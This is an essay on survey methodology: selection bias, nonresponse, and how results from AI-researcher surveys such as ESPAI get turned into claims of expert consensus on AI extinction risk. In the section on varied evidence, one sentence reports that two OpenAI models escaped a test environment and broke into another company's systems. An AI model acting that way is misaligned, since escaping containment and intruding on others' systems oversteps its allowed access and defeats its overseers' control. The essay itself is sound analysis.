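The University of Chicago's business school started its panel in 2011 as the IGM Economic Experts Panel, and the school's Clark Center now runs it. The organisers choose several dozen senior economists from leading American universities, aiming for a mix of fields, ages and political views. Members receive a statement about policy and answer on a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", or say that they are uncertain or have no opinion. They also rate their confidence from 1 to 10 and can add a comment. The centre publishes each answer next to the member's name, so anyone can see who did not reply.

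In 2013 the economists Roger Gordon and Gordon Dahl analysed the panel's early answers and found broad agreement, especially on questions with a large research literature, and little sign of liberal and conservative camps. This is good evidence that the panel's members agree more than public debate suggests, but weaker evidence about the profession, because people from a few top departments may share views that are less common elsewhere. A broader survey of American Economic Association members somewhat reduces this worry. It found that agreement on many propositions had increased over four decades (Geide-Stevenson and La Parra Perez, 2021, *Consensus among economists 2020*).

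Selection has the same effect on a result whether the organisers or the respondents cause it. If the organisers are twice as likely to appoint a worried person as an unworried one, a field that is 30% worried will get a panel that is about 46% worried, even if every member answers every question. An emailed survey with a selection ratio of 2 would have the same error.

Balancing the panel would not solve this, because a panel with equal numbers of worried and unworried researchers will be 50% worried whatever the field thinks. A balanced panel is still useful for learning each side's arguments or finding points on which both agree.

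When nearly everyone replies, "uncertain" and "no opinion" become the main gaps in the data. For example, in a hypothetical panel of 40, 24 members agree with a statement, 4 disagree, 6 are uncertain, 4 have no opinion and 2 don't reply.

| Agreement as a share of | Result |
|---|---|
| Members who took a side | 86% |
| Those members and the uncertain | 71% |
| Everyone who replied | 63% |
| The whole panel | 60% |

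All four figures are correct, but a headline would probably use the first. Someone who chooses "uncertain" has usually considered the question and found the evidence mixed, so leaving out these answers exaggerates agreement. "No opinion" is harder to interpret, because it may mean that the subject is outside the member's field or that the member would rather not be quoted on it.

Publishing names makes the second reason more likely. It also discourages the strategic exaggeration that worried Pindyck, since colleagues can hold members to their answers. Senior professors with secure jobs can probably answer candidly, but an engineer at an AI company may not be able to. A panel of AI researchers with published names might therefore get complete answers from academics and many "no opinion" answers from industry.

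### What surveys of AI researchers could borrow

| Practice | Used by | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate survey links for different groups, such as academia and industry | Howard and Sylvan | Very little, but the groups must be large enough to protect anonymity |
| "No opinion" and "outside my expertise" as answers | The Chicago panel, in part | Fewer numerical answers, and harder comparisons with earlier rounds |
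| Asking which range of answers a person would accept | Drupp and colleagues | One more question |
| Calling a random group of nonrespondents | Drupp and colleagues | Months of work, possibly for only a few numbers |
| Publishing results before and after cleaning the data | Pindyck, in part | Almost nothing |

Separate survey links for each group give the most useful information for the effort, because they show which groups answered without connecting anyone's name to an opinion. The response rate for each question should also be calculated as a share of everyone invited. Howard and Sylvan published both figures, so readers can see how few people answered the hardest questions.

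Asking experts for an acceptable range can reveal agreement that isn't visible in their single estimates. Drupp and colleagues collected discount rates ranging from 0% to 10%, yet 77% of the experts could accept 2%. AI researchers who put the probability of a disaster at 1%, 5% and 10% may also have overlapping ranges, in which case the differences between their answers matter less than they seem to.

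One drawback of a "no opinion" option is that some respondents who now enter 5% would choose it instead, which could move the median of the remaining answers in either direction. A survey team could give the option to a random half of respondents to see how many of the usual answers come from people who would rather not give a number. The other half's answers would remain comparable with earlier rounds.

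A standing panel would cost more, but it could show whether a rise in worry is a real change of opinion, because the same people would answer each time. Paying 400 researchers $50 per survey for four short surveys would cost $80,000 a year, not counting staff.

The organisers should draw names at random from a list of researchers instead of choosing prominent ones, and keep the answers anonymous. Some invitees will still refuse to join, so the panel's average level of worry could be as biased as any other survey's. The trend over time would be more trustworthy, provided that few members drop out and that answering questions about AI risk four times a year does not change what they think.

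## From a survey result to a claim of expert consensus

In 2025 more than 50,000 people signed an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", according to Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. If a government adopted that rule, someone would have to decide whether such a consensus existed, probably by surveying researchers.

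An argument from a survey to expert consensus has five steps:

1. A certain share of respondents said X.
2. The respondents represent the people invited.
3. The people invited are the relevant experts.
4. Their answers express considered judgement.
5. Agreement among such people is evidence that X is true.

The first four steps support a claim about what experts believe. The fifth step uses that claim as a reason for other people to believe X.

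### How "half of respondents" became "half of AI researchers"

In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, Tegmark (2023) asked TIME readers to imagine that half of all astronomers gave an approaching asteroid at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. He then wrote that in a recent survey "half of AI researchers" had said the same about AI, and repeated the figure later in the article.

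Tegmark linked to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), which reports that 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to a long-run outcome that was "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". Another 25% gave it no chance, and only 17% of the people contacted had responded. Tegmark attributed the respondents' answers to researchers in general, replaced "extremely bad" with extinction, which was only an example, and left out the assumption that high-level machine intelligence will exist. The question closest to his wording, which AI Impacts put to some respondents, asked directly about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5%, so fewer than half of those respondents gave 10% or more.

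The claim spread anyway. Futurism quoted Tegmark's sentence, and the campaigner Tristan Harris and the historian Yuval Noah Harari used versions of it. In a correction titled *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, Sundin pointed out that Harris's version, about human inability to control AI, came from a question that only 162 people had answered, 81 of whom gave a probability of 10% or more. He described the 162 answers as a 4% response rate.

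The correction also contains an error. AI Impacts asked only a random subset of respondents that question, so most of the people Sundin counted as not answering had never seen it. Asking only a random subset increases the margin of error, here to about eight points, but doesn't add nonresponse bias. Tegmark's figure could also have come from the outcome question, which 559 people answered.

Sundin had a better case when he objected to singling out the most alarming result. On the outcome question, 20% of respondents gave an extremely good outcome at least a 50% chance, while only 9% gave an extremely bad outcome at least that chance. The online TIME article, last modified in August 2026, still contains both of Tegmark's sentences. A small change in wording would have made them accurate. Scientific American's critical article about the next round, for example, wrote "half of respondents".

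A correctly reported share can still mislead readers about what respondents meant. In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace says one weakness of the ESPAI is that nobody knows exactly which extremely bad outcomes respondents have in mind, and some wrote in risks other than extinction. She replies that the difference between extinction and something similarly terrible isn't important for many purposes. That is a good answer if the purpose is to decide whether the risk deserves attention, but it doesn't justify a headline about extinction.

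### How much selection a claim can withstand

Even if nobody knows the selection ratio, a survey's defenders can argue that their claim would still be true with a fair amount of selection. The ratio at which the claim would fail is the odds implied by the reported share divided by the odds at which the claim fails. For example, a share of 40% has odds of 0.67 and a share of 20% has odds of 0.25, so a selection ratio of about 2.7 would make a true share of 20% appear as 40%. A ratio of about 8 would make a true share of 80% appear as 97%.

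| Survey result | Ratio that cuts it to 50% | To 20% | To 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38% gave an extremely bad outcome from AI at least a 10% chance (ESPAI, 2023) | Already below | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| 51% gave extinction through loss of control at least a 10% chance (ESPAI, 2023) | 1.04 | 4.2 | 9.4 |
| 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (Field, 2025) | 3.3 | 13 | 30 |
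| 97% of climate specialists saw a significant human role in warming (2009) | 32 | 129 | 291 |

The ratio needed depends on the claim as well as the survey. "Most experts believe X" requires a true share above 50%. "Many experts take X seriously" has no exact threshold, but 10% is reasonable. One worried expert is enough to refute the claim that no expert worries about X.

A high enough response rate would prove each claim without assuming anything about the people who did not answer. In the worst case, all of them disagree, so the true share who agree is the response rate multiplied by the share of respondents who agree.

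| Claim | Response rate needed if 40% of respondents agree | If 60% agree | If 97% agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most experts believe X | No rate is enough | Over 83% | Over 52% |
| Many experts take X seriously (at least 10%) | 25% | 17% | Just over 10% |
| It is false that no expert worries about X | One sincere answer | One sincere answer | One sincere answer |

The 2023 ESPAI had a 15% response rate, so its results alone do not prove that even 10% of the researchers it contacted gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. That claim requires only a mild assumption, though, because it would be false only if researchers who gave at least a 10% chance were more than 5.5 times as likely to respond as the others. The claim that *most* of the researchers contacted gave at least a 10% chance is much less secure. It is true of respondents on only one of the four questions, and even there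 it would not hold for everyone contacted if those who gave at least a 10% chance were 1.04 times as likely to respond as the others.

Nonresponse cannot overturn the weakest claim, that some AI researchers worry about existential risk. Grace argues that people have often assumed or said that nobody who works in AI worries about it, which would be a strong reason for the public to relax if it were true. The survey disproves this. Some respondents may have ticked boxes carelessly, as in the COVID-19 origins survey, but that might explain a handful of worried answers, hardly a thousand. However, knowing that some researchers worry gives no information about the balance of opinion.

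News reports often mix these stronger and weaker claims. Sandle, for example, reported both a majority for slowing or stopping frontier development and unease that was "no longer confined to a small group of safety campaigners". If the share was only just over half, a ratio barely above 1 would remove the majority, but reducing the share to 10% would take a ratio of about 9. The claim about unease is therefore much safer than the claim of a majority.

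The same arithmetic would apply to a ban that ends when scientists agree superintelligence is safe. Suppose the law defined consensus as 80% agreement and a survey found 90%. If people who thought superintelligence was safe were 2.25 times as likely to answer as everyone else, the true share would be 80%. A government relying on such a survey would need a much higher response rate than AI surveys usually get, or would need to follow up with the people who didn't answer.

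### Whether the people invited are the right experts

Researchers who publish machine learning papers know how to train models, but they have no special training in how governments, economies or armies will respond to those models. A forecast of human extinction depends on all of these responses. Sundin compared asking AI researchers about the dangers of artificial general intelligence to asking the Wright brothers about the risks of flying in a jumbo jet.

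That comparison was better in 2023 than it is now. *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 letter from AI company staff, says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Researchers today have far more direct experience with capable systems than the 2022 respondents had.

Grace replies more generally that there is no alternative to guessing. Any decision to regulate a technology or leave it alone is a bet on its future, and she would rather hear the guesses of many fairly well-informed people than rely on those of whoever makes the decision. She also warns that the forecasts are rough and should prompt more careful analysis. Her argument justifies asking AI researchers, but not treating their answers as expert findings about extinction. Researchers have a much stronger claim to expertise on narrower questions, such as whether current methods can keep a model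 from evading its safeguards.

Specialists in AI risk know the arguments best, but inviting only them creates a different problem, since many chose the subject because they were already worried. If 20% of a field is worried and worried people are ten times as likely to specialise in safety, 71% of the specialists will have been worried before they studied the subject. A team can avoid much of the dispute over who counts as an expert by naming its sampling frame, such as "authors at six AI venues", instead of calling its respondents "experts". This description is less impressive, but it lets readers judge for themselves what those authors are likely to know.

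### Whether the answers are considered

Many ESPAI respondents had barely thought about the long-run effects of AI before giving a probability in the survey. Some evidence suggests that such estimates can change greatly with how the question is presented. Grace describes a study by Ezra Karger and colleagues in which one group first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then answered in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those of people asked in the usual way.

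Researchers' behaviour raises a similar doubt. The EA Forum post *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* observed that if half of machine learning researchers saw a 10% chance that their work would end in catastrophe, they would be much more concerned than they seem in public. A commenter replied that the survey numbers may not be all-things-considered beliefs, as the post assumed. A researcher might answer "10%" because an argument leads to that number and still, on balance, not believe it.

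Grace makes three points in reply:

- Someone who really thinks the chance is 0.0001%, but feels obliged to enter a whole number, would enter 0 or 1, not 5.
- Many respondents gave 10% or more, and it would be strange if all of those were confused ways of writing a tiny number.
- Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher probabilities, so further thought doesn't seem to make the numbers collapse.

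The third point is the best, although people who had thought about the subject and dismissed it may have been less willing to answer. Some people who work on the problem full time also give high numbers in public. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. He has clearly thought about the question, but his answer isn't evidence that a busy computer vision researcher has.

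According to Grace, only one study has found the effect of the "1 in X" format, and it wasn't a study of AI researchers. The ESPAI team could test for the effect by using that format with a random tenth of the next sample. If the median fell from 5% to one in a million, the usual figure would reflect the question's format more than researchers' beliefs.

### When agreement is evidence

Experts can also agree for reasons that have nothing to do with the truth. In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, the philosopher Boaz Miller describes three ways this can happen. They may be right by luck, they may all be wrong because of a shared bias or misleading evidence, or they may be presenting a united front for some other purpose. Miller's example of a united front is a 1956 report on atomic radiation by the US National Academy of Sciences. The geneticists who drafted it concealed major disagreements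 about safe doses, partly because they feared that physicists would otherwise claim the subject, and partly because they thought the public couldn't cope with uncertainty.

Miller argues that we may infer knowledge from agreement when knowledge is the best explanation of it. This is likely when the experts share standards of evidence and mean the same things by their terms, several different kinds of evidence appear to agree, and the people who agree are socially diverse. Each condition is a matter of degree. In his hypothetical example, many kinds of studies all find passive smoking harmless, but tobacco companies paid for every one. We would be right to distrust this evidence even though it looks varied.

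Miller reviews the main alternatives in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*. Naomi Oreskes, who counted climate abstracts, judges a consensus by the quality of the theory behind it, including its successful predictions and the range of evidence for it. Miller objects that the consensus then adds no credibility, because a well-supported theory would be just as credible if only a minority accepted it. People who can assess the evidence directly have little need of a survey, but everyone else has to rely partly on who agrees and why.

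Human-caused warming does well on Miller's conditions. Claims about AI catastrophe do less well:

- **Shared meaning.** Some of Field's respondents supported concern about catastrophic risks and also thought people overstated them, so "concern" covers a wide range of views.
- **Varied evidence.** Incidents bear on whether companies can control their models. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes how two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into another company's systems. But nothing comparable tests whether a loss of control would end in extinction.
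- **Diversity.** Academics and industry researchers gave the same median on the ESPAI's extinction question, which counts in the claim's favour, although about nine in ten of the people invited were men.

Nonresponse adds another rival explanation, that the agreement exists only among the people who answered. It can also make the respondents less diverse without anyone noticing, for example if sceptical engineers at companies rarely reply.

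Condorcet's jury theorem gives a mathematical reason to trust majorities. If 101 people independently judge a yes-or-no question, and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. That falls to about 2% if each person's chance is only 40%. If they all copy one colleague, the group is only as reliable as that colleague. Miller notes that it is unclear how to tell whether the theorem's conditions hold in a real case. AI researchers read the same papers and follow the same incidents, so their judgements are not fully independent, and nobody has a track record on extinction that could show how accurate their judgement is.

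Philosophers also disagree about whether a survey can detect a consensus. Miller's review describes Steve Fuller's view that agreement among a random group of surveyed people is merely "accidental", since they may have understood the question differently and paraphrasing can make their agreement look larger or smaller. Miller is less strict, but he defines a consensus as a position that members of a field jointly accept and build on, whatever each believes in private. He would look for it in teaching and research practice. Scientists have this kind of consensus that HIV causes AIDS, despite a few dissenters, but not on whether AI is likely to cause a catastrophe.

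The AI results don't look like a consensus, since 48% of respondents gave a disaster at least a 10% chance and 25% gave it no chance. Tegmark's argument doesn't need a consensus, though. If a quarter of astronomers gave an asteroid a 10% chance of killing everyone, governments would be right to investigate, and it would take a selection ratio of about 2.8 to reduce his "half" to a quarter. The weak point of his analogy is that astronomers can calculate an orbit and check each other's work, so their estimate would be more informative than an AI researcher's guess.

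### What a letter from AI company staff can establish

*Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July 2026. By that evening it had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list, and the total soon passed 1,200. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* accurately described the signatories as more than a thousand of the people building the most powerful AI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) went further, describing America's "AI architects" as converging on a "chilling consensus".

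The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a count of signatures by employer, with staff numbers from LinkedIn.

| Company | Share who signed | Signatures | Employees (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |
| All three | 4.2% | 1,095 | 26,300 |

Even a rough denominator is unusual for a letter, but these percentages still don't measure support, because many of the other 96% may agree with the letter. The staff numbers also include people who don't do research. Anthropic's staff were five times as likely to sign as Google DeepMind's. They may have been more worried, or just more comfortable signing, since Anthropic endorsed the letter and its chief executive signed it. But OpenAI also endorsed it, and its staff signed at a third of Anthropic's rate.

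The letter is better evidence that worried insiders exist than any anonymous survey, because its signatures can't be attributed to careless box-ticking. Hundreds of people, including Meta's chief scientist, signed the statement that there is "a real risk" of AI progress accelerating beyond our ability to understand or control it.

The signatories did not give a probability, mention extinction or ask for a slowdown now. Thezvi thinks the drafters deliberately kept the wording ambiguous to attract more signatures. Yet he also concludes that many lab employees are "terrified", which goes beyond the text. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, told Nolan they don't want a pause.

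Tyler Johnston, who runs an AI watchdog group, told Nolan that the agreement was striking because the companies are bitter rivals. This is essentially Miller's diversity condition, and it is partly persuasive because competitors share fewer motives than colleagues do. But all of the companies might welcome rules that also bind their rivals, and Axios reported that many people dismissed Hubinger's warning as marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing. An anonymous poll of all staff at each company would be a much better guide to how many agree.

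### What a report should disclose

Readers can judge most of these steps themselves if a survey report includes five pieces of information. The table shows what that information would look like for the 2023 ESPAI.

| Disclosure | 2023 ESPAI |
|---|---|
| Sampling frame | Authors at five AI conferences and one journal: about 21,800 names, of whom the team contacted 18,459 |
| Invitation text | Subject described as "the future of AI progress"; team members' names, affiliations and links to earlier rounds; $50 payment |
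| Response rate | 15% answered at least one question and 14% finished |
| Checks on nonrespondents | Sex, region, employer and citations of 589 people; nothing on their opinions |
| Ratio that would overturn the headline | For "38% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance": 2.5 to cut it to 20%, 5.5 to cut it to 10% |

AI Impacts published nearly everything in the first four rows, which is more than most teams do. The last row takes one line of arithmetic, and survey reports should include it as routinely as a margin of error. Survey teams should decide what share counts as "most" or "many" before seeing the results, so that they can't pick whichever threshold makes their headline look safest.

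A survey team should publish its full invitation, including the sender, subject line and any links, since these can reveal more than the stated topic. If the team tried several versions, it should publish the response rate and main result for each.

A news story could cover most of this in one sentence: "Of 18,459 authors of AI papers contacted in 2023, 15% responded, and 38% of those who answered the question said advanced AI had at least a 10% chance of leading to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction."
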